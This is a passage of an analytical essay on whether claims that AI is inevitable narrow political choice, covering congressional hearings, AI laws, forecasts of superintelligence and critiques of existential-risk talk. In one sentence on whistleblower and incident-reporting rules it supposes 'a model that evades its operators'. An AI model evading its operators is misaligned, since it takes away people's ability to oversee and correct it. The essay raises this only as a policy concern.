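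Carrico's picture of a public that waits happily for rescue is therefore mostly an assumption. The experiments show only that people with something at stake can become somewhat more favourable to a modest restriction once they think it is certain. Laurin and colleagues doubted that this would extend to something abhorrent, such as a decree that the state would arrange all marriages. They also suggested that citizens put up with a regime while it seems permanent and turn against it when they see similar regimes fall. If they are right, one government stopping an AI system that its makers had called unstoppable might rouse more people than any criticism of how futurists advertise.

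## How inevitability claims narrow political choice

If inevitability claims narrow political choice, they do so mainly among the people who write laws and budgets. The critics say these claims can lead them to stop considering an option before the public has heard of it. But legislators who hear that nobody can stop a technology keep all their legal powers, so the critics have to explain how hearing this could stop legislators from using them.

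### From a forecast to a lost option

Suppose consultants tell a state government that driverless lorries will carry all its freight within fifteen years. Investors who believe them move their money from railways to lorry companies. Officials stop discussing rail subsidies because nobody wants to spend public money on a doomed industry. The governor sets up an advisory board and fills it with engineers from the lorry companies, who understand the vehicles best. The state then builds special lanes, and the railway closes. Fifteen years later lorries carry the freight and the consultants say their forecast was right, though nobody ever voted against railways.

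In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente argued that expectations help to produce the future they describe, because they attract investment, make some projects look legitimate and define people's roles. Van Lente and Arie Rip had earlier described how an option becomes a promise and then a requirement. Once engineers have promised a capability and funders have paid for it, everyone involved treats non-delivery as a failure, even if few people wanted the capability in the first place.

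Inevitability claims can also constrain the governments that make them. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises a comparison by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such strategies lead to a "lock-in", because investments must produce returns and promises must be kept. But the governments also concluded that the uncertainty called for state leadership and intervention, so a belief in inevitability doesn't always lead to a hands-off policy.

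Early commitments matter because they are hard to undo. Winner's example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed with public money. It suited only large farms, and about 32,000 people lost their jobs. By the time an organisation representing farm workers sued the university, growers had already rebuilt the industry around the machine. Winner concluded that people have most freedom to choose when a technology first appears. But David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that this is also when they know least about what it will do.

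A forecast can influence everyone without ruling out any option that would have worked. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. By contrast, if driverless lorries would have beaten the railway on cost whatever the state did, the officials who gave up on rail only saved some money. A critic therefore has to show that the abandoned option could have worked, and that people abandoned it because of the forecast and not because they disliked it.

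### Winner and Kurzweil before Congress

On 9 April 2003 Kurzweil and Winner both testified at a House Committee on Science hearing on nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules (*The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). Kurzweil said machines were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. He thought society could not give the field up, because researchers were advancing it on hundreds of fronts at once. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, increasing the dangers and reducing the benefits. He concluded that people had "no choice" but to guide the field in a constructive direction.

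Winner told the committee that the promoters of a new technology, who have most to gain from it in the short run, usually speak first and loudest. Often they use "a clever ploy" and announce that the changes are inevitable. He said this suggests that people who have only just heard of the changes "have no legitimate role in the negotiations" (abridged testimony in NetFuture, 2003). He quoted the motto of the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago: "Science Finds - Industry Applies - Man Conforms." Winner later wrote about the advocates of a posthuman condition in *Resistance Is Futile* (2004). The title is what the Borg, a collective of half-mechanical beings in *Star Trek*, tell people they are about to absorb.

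Kurzweil plainly meant what he said, though the word "ploy" suggests that promoters don't. He also argued that a ban would be hard to enforce, and a committee can examine that argument. Still, a sincere claim of inevitability can discourage latecomers as much as an insincere one.

The hearing partly confirms Winner's account. Winner (2003) reported that he was the only witness to question the basic case for funding nanotechnology ahead of other national needs. Representative Nick Smith spoke of "nanotech's inevitable impact on our lives". He supported research into the social consequences and expected it to weaken the groups calling for a moratorium. In his approach, the research served to reassure people about a decision already made.

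But Congress also adopted a version of Winner's proposal that small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, hear the experts and advise Congress. According to *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003), House members debated two versions in May and adopted the Republican one. The law that President George W. Bush signed that December still listed citizens' panels among the ways of gathering public opinion. The panels could advise on nanotechnology but could not refuse to fund it, and the House bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years.

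The technology did not develop as the witnesses expected. *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), the testimony of Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, described factories that would assemble products atom by atom. Peterson dismissed bans as infeasible because a "vast international economic and military momentum" was pushing towards this goal, and she cited an estimate that a concentrated project could reach it in ten to fifteen years. Governments spent billions on nanotechnology, and researchers produced useful materials and much smaller transistors, but nobody has built the factories she described.

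Winner's own examples also count against any simple theory that inevitability claims foreclose political choice. American planners promised nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter" and kept quiet about waste and safety. When the problems came out in the 1970s and 1980s, public support collapsed and companies stopped ordering reactors. In Europe, people who had never been asked about genetically modified food refused to buy it. In both cases, treating the outcome as settled seems to have strengthened the opposition.

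### The Senate's AI hearings

The most detailed study of inevitability claims before legislators is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). It analyses about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings called Oversight of AI, held in 2023 and 2024 and chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. The testimony ranged from general principles of regulation to journalism and election deepfakes.

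Leach first tabulated the witnesses and the interests they represented. She then marked statements of one to six lines in the testimony and grouped them into themes. As she worked, she wrote memos on the shared understandings of AI that arose in the hearings. She was guided by Steven Lukes, who argued that power often works by shaping what people take their own interests to be, and by Winner, who argued that general beliefs about technology affect how people govern new technologies.

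She found that witnesses and senators repeatedly said that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell combined the first two claims when he valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

Leach quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" because anyone could obtain the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker also said there was no way to put the genie back. Altman never called AI inevitable, but contrasted releasing it gradually, so that people could come to grips with it, with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach objects that Altman left out the possibility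 of not building it.

Dally's statement is the easiest to defend, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. But that doesn't mean nobody can prevent the next model, which may need a data centre that inspectors could find. The genie metaphor obscures this difference because it implies that after one release, later ones can't be stopped.

At the second hearing, in July 2023, Blumenthal said of the pause in AI development that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush in the Wild West, with everybody trying to get to the gold and few officers to stop the crimes. Leach reads this as an example of how belief in inevitability leads a legislator to rule out a policy even though he knows that experts support it. Two of those experts, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, testified at the same hearing.

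The gold rush comparison is a weak argument against a pause, because a shortage of officers is a reason to appoint some. Blumenthal was also predicting the conduct of an institution in which he had a vote. If enough senators say that Congress will never order a pause, it won't, partly because they said so. This is the closest parallel in the hearings to Merton's bank.

Yet Leach goes too far when she says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow the technology or limit the companies' power. At the first hearing, Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* sets out a bipartisan framework that included an independent oversight body and a licensing regime, under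 which officials could refuse a licence. Blumenthal used the gold rush image again at the last hearing, in September 2024, but by then it had become an argument for acting quickly. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he welcomes testimony that it was not yet too late to act and warns that Congress might again do too little too late, as it had with social media.

### What the hearings can show about cause

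Leach's thematic analysis does a good job of showing that talk of inevitability was common, who used it and what they used it to argue for. But she gives representative examples rather than counts, so a reader can't tell how often anyone said the opposite.

No one can show that the witnesses changed the senators' minds without knowing what the senators thought beforehand. Senator Booker, for instance, used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, four months before Dally used it as a witness at the third, which makes it doubtful that Booker got it from him. Booker may have picked it up from other people in the industry or from newspapers, or he may simply have known the expression.

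The witness list is also less one-sided than Leach suggests when she says participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. In her text she counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but her appendix lists 21 people. Eight of them are listed with only a technology company as their affiliation. She gives an industry label to three more (Bengio, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell), all of whom have criticised the large companies. Her description fits the first three hearings much better, and all her main examples of inevitability claims come from those.

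The choice of witnesses can still affect which options senators hear about. Leach cites Nathan Schneider's warning that when people believe only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it, they give its makers undue influence. The governor's advisory board in the lorry example illustrates this. At the first hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. A senator who heard only from companies might think this was the only option.

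Leach sees a contradiction when industry representatives call AI unstoppable but warn that heavy regulation would stifle it. Most of them could answer that AI will arrive somewhere whatever Congress does, and that regulation determines only whether American companies build it. That answer is consistent, but it means accepting that laws can change who builds AI and when.

Researchers would need different evidence to establish a cause. They could follow a bill through its drafts and ask the staff who removed a provision why they did. They could also show legislative aides the same policy with and without a statement that AI is unstoppable, and see whether the statement changed what they judged realistic.

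### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for determinism in campaigners' texts rather than in hearings. They used Sheila Jasanoff's concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of a desirable future that a group builds into its institutions and expects science and technology to deliver. They chose one text for each of three camps: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for people who fear extinction; Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for those who want to accelerate technology; and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR, for critics of present harms.

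They compared texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR on what future each advocated, who would win and lose, what part science played, and whether AI's development was depicted as inevitable or as something people can shape. They found determinism in all three. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments build an "off switch" for superintelligence. Andreessen treats free markets and technology as the only way to achieve prosperity. DAIR rejects technological determinism, but expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities organise against it.

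This use of "determinism" is so broad that it covers almost anyone with a strong opinion. "Disaster will follow unless governments act" is a conditional prediction, and people publish it because they hope to make governments act. DAIR even insists on the right not to build a harmful system, which is the option that inevitability claims are supposed to remove. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue more convincingly that each camp presents its own remedy as the only one. *The Problem*, for example, offers little encouragement to readers who think the danger is real but prefer some other safeguard.

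They find determinist assumptions in government policy as well. The US executive order of 2023, for instance, set special requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, as if danger rose steadily with computing power. They admit that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. They also cite Onur Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft European AI Act. The respondents disagreed about what AI is and how far law should guide it, so Europe's legislators evidently had alternatives to consider.

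Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments take a pragmatic approach by running small trials, recording the harms AI causes and revising the rules in response. This is sensible for hiring software or medical scanners, but someone has to build a system before anyone can observe its effects, so a government that relied on this method alone would never decide whether to build one. They reply that pragmatists can also use foresight and treat worst cases as hypotheses to test. That answer works less well if a failed test would be a catastrophe, and they leave the question open.

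### The laws that passed

Inevitability claims do not reliably stop legislators from regulating AI. They have passed several laws that apply to the companies building the most capable models.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models | The Commission can fine a company and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
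| California, SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | None; the state can seek fines |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report incidents | None; the state can seek fines |
| White House Accord (2026) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None; the accord is voluntary |

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, as WXXI News reported in October 2026. Illinois has passed an AI bill, SB 315, and California's legislators took up others in 2026.

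The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade companies to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of disaster, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. So legislators did consider prohibiting some releases, and voted to do it. The law lost this important provision when Governor Kathy Hochul, under heavy pressure from the industry, negotiated a version closer to California's, which relies on publication and reporting. Lobbyists can apply that kind of pressure without claiming that anything is inevitable.

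Federal politicians have tried to limit political choice about AI more directly, through legislation. In May 2025 Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee that he would support a moratorium on regulating AI, according to Tech Policy Press. The House voted that month to stop the states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1.

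The White House Accord shows that a government can claim to have acted while asking for little. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, he also vowed that week never to "stifle" AI, having said a few days earlier that the country was not going to put on the brakes. His position differs from Kurzweil's in 2003, because a president who promises not to slow AI presumably thinks it can be slowed.

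### How to build it and whether to build it

Peterson told Congress in 2003 that society usually does not say yes or no to a technology, "but instead moves forward with appropriate controls". The AI laws fit her description. Legislators have argued about what companies must publish, how quickly they must report an accident and how large the fines should be, but none of the measures in the table puts to a vote whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

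Legislatures can decide such questions. In the 1960s, supporters of an American supersonic airliner argued that such aircraft were coming anyway, and that the country would lose the market to the British, the French and the Soviets if it hesitated. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop paying for the project, and the airliner never flew. The Europeans did build Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service. The European Union's AI Act also bans particular uses of AI, including systems that give citizens social scores and most systems that read employees' emotions at work.

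Controlling a technology can sometimes amount to refusing it. The United States never banned nuclear power, but after the 1970s safety requirements and rising costs made new reactors so unattractive that companies ordered almost none for three decades. A strict licensing regime for AI could have a similar effect. Whatever Blumenthal believed about a pause in 2023, he still supported the power to block AI deployment in 2025. That September, he and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

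The charge therefore fails on how companies build AI, which legislators have debated at length and sometimes settled against the companies' wishes. It is much stronger on whether to build superintelligence at all, but even there the only evidence that inevitability claims narrowed the debate is a few remarks at hearings. Other explanations are at least as good. Many legislators want the medical and economic benefits, some fear falling behind China, and no American state could settle the matter alone.

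Legislatures also have more say over a technology when public money funds it. Congress had to vote on the supersonic airliner because taxpayers were paying for it, and Winner could challenge the case for nanotechnology because the committee was considering a spending bill. Private investors fund most of the work on advanced AI, so companies can proceed without asking a legislature for anything. Opponents have to assemble a majority to stop the work, which otherwise continues. A claim of inevitability is therefore most useful to supporters, who benefit when legislatures don't act.

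## The charge of distraction

Legislators can also neglect one technology because everybody is talking about another. Carrico accuses the Singularitarians of causing this neglect. In the text that the P2P Foundation reproduced, he dismisses talk of superintelligence as "non-existing non-proximate not-exactly coherent handwaving" and says it diverts attention from real problems that are already hard to explain to laypeople. His examples include malware, threats to network security and limits on access to knowledge.

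He also thinks the distraction serves established companies and armed forces. In P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he argues that talk of "existential risk" steers public debate towards geoengineering, enormous infrastructure and centrally coordinated responses, which suit them.

In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. He wrote that scientists and engineers should work on problems such as terrorism, nuclear proliferation, poverty, climate change and AIDS instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies".

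Carrico and Horgan each claim that superintelligence is impossible or very remote, and that people who discuss it neglect something else. The first claim does not establish the second, because people can spend time on a fantasy without neglecting anything else, as most readers of fantasy novels do.

### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, explains how people come to treat a speculative technology's consequences as if they were urgent. They start with what he calls an "if-and-then" sentence, and then the "if" disappears. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to killing. But some enthusiasts for life extension, Nordmann says, shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, which turns a question for philosophers into a demand to support a research programme.

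Nordmann criticized other arguments that drop the "if" from claims about future technology. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan described agriculture, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend human nature, which makes brain implants seem like a continuation of an old practice. Nordmann replied that plumbing made the world easier to live in for people who stayed as limited as before. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that anyone who describes a 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann compared this argument to that of creationists who demand equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. The comparison is partly unfair, because Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which does not require it to be as likely as its opposite.

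Nordmann thinks this matters because ethical concern is a scarce resource. While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, which can change a patient's movements and mood at the flick of a switch. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) gave the same warning to researchers who wanted to immediately close the gap between the science and the ethics of nanotechnology, because ethicists in a hurry might fill it with speculation.

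A 2023 editorial in *Nature* similarly told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds with an elementary rule of risk management, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Sensible owners insure their houses, for example, even though most houses never burn down. The rule is sound, but insurers can estimate the risk of fire from past records, which don't exist for superintelligence. Armin Grunwald, who studies technology assessment, accepts speculation about future technologies if the people speculating make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on, though he would not call it applied ethics. Nordmann would probably have few objections, since he welcomes thought experiments that nobody mistakes for forecasts.

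He did accept some long-range worries. Concern about global warming was acceptable to him because the public and politicians had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough. He also suggested that people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether it underlies currently funded research. Both tests apply to AI in 2026.

### The old dismissals and the evidence of 2026

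Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, denied that technological progress was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. He overstated this when he wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", since the American death rate from stroke, adjusted for age, had fallen by more than half since his childhood. In any case, Good's intelligence explosion requires acceleration only in the design of machines, so slow progress in cancer drugs is no evidence against it.

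One of Nordmann's examples of foolish extrapolation was half right. In 2002 patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Workshop participants calculated that such patients might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported an implant with which a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produced 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but the trend continued much longer than Nordmann seemed to expect. He was right that such a device would not simply read thoughts, because it decodes the patient's attempts to move her mouth.

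METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has since measured AI's progress by estimating each model's "time horizon", the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth, which is small compared with the sixtyfold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. However, a model that succeeds half the time on well-defined tasks may still perform poorly as a colleague.

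Standard tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models.

The companies report that AI is doing more of their research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic sells Claude and used its own models to make these ratings. People still supervised the work. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, predicts in his newsletter *Import AI 458* that people might soon build a system able to develop its own successor. Such a system would start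 the feedback loop Good described.

There is also good evidence that the loop has not started. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported that AI agents had done all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor draw the lesson that "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", although two cases are very few to generalise from. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but their software releases by only 30 per cent.

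No laboratory appears to have shown that AI has lastingly doubled the speed of its research. According to Epoch's September 2026 figures, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This steady rise is hard to reconcile with research suddenly becoming twice as fast. But AI could still be contributing a lot if each improvement is getting harder to find, as happened with Moore's law.

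Many forecasters also expect a long wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about an AGI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. These answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, the year in Bostrom's sentence. The institute has said, however, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

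AI easily passes Nordmann's test about funding, since OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and investors are paying for the attempt. It only partly passes his test about trends. Models have become more capable, but reaching superintelligence would still require progress to continue well beyond anything METR can measure.

Carrico's description has therefore aged unevenly. Superintelligence still does not exist, but forecasters now dispute whether it is "non-proximate". His complaint about coherence has held up better. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, the ARC Prize Foundation scored it at 62.7 per cent on a test of general reasoning with the foundation's standard software, and at 99.9 per cent with software that used features OpenAI had designed. People who disagree about which score counts will also struggle to agree on when AGI has arrived.

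### Normal technology

Critics of the Singularity can accept all of this progress. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future. But Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that "normal" does not mean mundane and that "we're not AI skeptics". He thinks AI could change the world as much as electricity did.

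*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's set of slides based on the essay, separates the invention of new methods from innovation, which turns them into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and organisations adapt to them. Benchmarks mostly measure invention. A model may outscore doctors in an examination, but a hospital still has to find a product that uses it, test the product, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners took decades to reorganise their buildings around electric motors. The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

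People can refuse, bargain or regulate at each of these stages. Carrico predicted piecemeal struggles over machine intelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor supply an argument this prediction lacked, which is that slow diffusion would give people the time and opportunities for such struggles.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) considers the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. Recursive self-improvement, Good's feedback loop, could be one, but he says he is not very worried about it. He still takes large changes seriously. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave that May, describes the automation of most cognitive labour as a possibility "worth taking seriously".

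*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that gradual effects do not make a technology normal. This is logically right, since nuclear weapons have also spread slowly and few people would conclude that governments should treat them like electricity. Diffusion also slows AI only where customers have to adopt it, and a laboratory can use its own model for research without waiting for customers such as hospitals to retrain their staff.

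The framework does imply some priorities for governments. A review in the online law journal Jotwell explains that the argument counts against laws meant to prevent a catastrophe from AGI, but not against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs, even when the somewhat stronger systems that will arrive soon cause them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) respond to a writer who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify restricting what companies release. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers find them, though they recognise that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience.

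### What headlines about extinction do

The claim about attention is easier to test than the claim about feasibility. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

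One group of participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter. Only the third experiment asked all three questions.

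Reading about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not make them think AI was less capable of causing immediate harms, and in the first experiment they thought it was slightly more capable. In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms clearly more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

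One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing so many is likely to produce some effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was .051, just above the usual cut-off of .05, and the drop did not appear in the larger third experiment.

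These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the charge, in which frightening stories about the far future make people forget the present. They are much weaker evidence about competition for limited space and money, because participants could give every danger the top score, while editors and foundations have to choose what to put on a front page or fund from a budget. They also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far in saying that Hoes checked the claim and that it "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

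### Editors, budgets and laws

Attention can go to the wrong subject without anyone intending it. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an interviewee who said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories about how AGI might go wrong. The interviewee added that this makes the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk does not necessarily lie there. A biased benefits formula, which harms people through thousands of dull decisions, is much harder to turn into a story.

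Governments have a mixed record. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. This is close to what the critics fear, although the serious risks included fraud and images of child abuse, which already occur. The United States Congress has legislated on a present harm but has passed nothing comparable on superintelligence. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which passed the House by 409 votes to 2, requires websites to remove intimate images published without the consent of the people shown, including images made with AI.

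In 2017 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the two kinds of concern need not compete. In his Slate Star Codex post *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*, he attacked a *Boston Review* article that sorted futurists into opposing camps, one concerned with algorithmic bias and others with the Singularity. He compared this to dividing climate scientists into those who study flooded cities and those who study hurricanes, when most people who worry about one also worry about the other. He also pointed to that year's Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI. Its organisers cared mainly about superintelligence, but they invited leading experts on algorithmic bias, and the participants endorsed principles that called for more work on both.

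The climate comparison works less well than Alexander suggests. Hurricanes and flooded cities have a common cause, so a country that cuts its emissions reduces both, but auditing a bank's lending software does nothing to control a superintelligence. He also admits that a city may have to choose between sea walls now and cleaner power stations later. The participants at Asilomar could agree on principles without committing any money, so their agreement is weak evidence of how they would have divided a budget.

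Alexander's argument is stronger where one measure serves both purposes. Rules that protect whistleblowers or require companies to report accidents help whether the problem is a faulty hiring program or a model that evades its operators. The House's failed moratorium on state AI laws would have blocked measures against either danger. Carrico's own example now concerns both camps, because a model that can break into computers by itself threatens network security and is also what people who fear superintelligence are watching for.

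People who fear extinction may even need the other concerns to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages and found that warnings about extinction mobilised people least. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. Such warnings apparently do little to distract the public from other concerns, and a campaigner who wants laws against superintelligence has good reason to start with jobs and children.

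### If superintelligence is near

Critics risk contradicting themselves if they make both the charge of distraction and the charge of foreclosure. They complain that no legislature has considered whether anyone should build a superintelligence. But legislators could not consider it without hearings, newspaper articles and arguments about a machine that does not exist, and Carrico calls that kind of talk a diversion. Critics who think superintelligence is impossible avoid the contradiction, since there would then be nothing to decide. Other critics have to accept that the public should spend some time on the subject, and argue about how much.

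If superintelligence is near, democratic critics are also no longer justified in treating forecasters as a curiosity. Carrico's certainty that the forecasters' arguments would never help anyone would be misplaced if some forecasters had correctly predicted what companies were about to build. A legislature would then want to know which forecasts had been accurate, and why.

The charge about values does not depend on the forecast, since even people who expected an obedient superintelligence next year could disagree about what to tell it to do. Nordmann thinks ethicists go wrong when they ask what the future will bring, because they then take the promised technology for granted. He would have them ask questions that apply whether the technology is two years away or fifty: why people should accept the promise, what problem it solves and what it requires of them now.

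The charge about public choice becomes more serious as superintelligence becomes more plausible, because the directors of a company trying to build it may be making an irreversible decision for everyone. If superintelligence is impossible, the company mostly wastes its investors' money, and the public has little reason to vote on the attempt, apart from the electricity and land it uses.

Short timelines make one piece of the critics' advice harder to follow. Nordmann praised the patience of ethicists who wait until a technology presents an actual problem, as they did with the toxicity of nanoparticles. Such patience works when the problem develops slowly enough for lawmakers to respond. In October 2026, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher was seventeen months away, and New York's RAISE Act will have taken about eighteen months to go from the legislature's vote to taking effect.

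## AI acceleration

AI acceleration is the position that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with few legal limits. Some technologists would welcome AI advancing faster than legislators can respond. Advocates of acceleration disagree about whether anyone could choose a different course. Andreessen insists that people can still shape the future, while the founders of the start-up Mechanize maintain that it is already determined. Altman is more cautious, but he has written as though the decisive moment had already passed.

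### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen helped write one of the first popular web browsers and now runs a venture capital firm that, according to Mother Jones, has invested in dozens of AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), he argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it forever. He describes a loop, which he calls the "techno-capital machine", in which markets turn inventions into cheaper goods, buyers spend what they save on other things, and entrepreneurs invent more to meet the new demand.

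Andreessen cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns in support of this loop, which sounds automatic. Yet he defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology to make sure that the law comes true, and a law of nature would not need that effort. His main complaint also concerns a technology that politics stopped. President Nixon proposed 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, but the country did not build them, and Andreessen blames bad ideas that "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission. He thinks Americans could still build the plants whenever they decide to. Near the end, he quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is "open, not predetermined".

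The charge of determinism mostly does not apply to Andreessen. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus contrasted working for a good future with declaring one inevitable and hoping for the best. This is unfair to Andreessen, who ends his manifesto by telling readers to build. Marcus also complained that Andreessen treats people who recognise risks as enemies, which is only partly fair. Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and he invites those who hold the ideas to become allies. But he also describes them as captured by "zombie ideas" and assumes that their fears are unwarranted.

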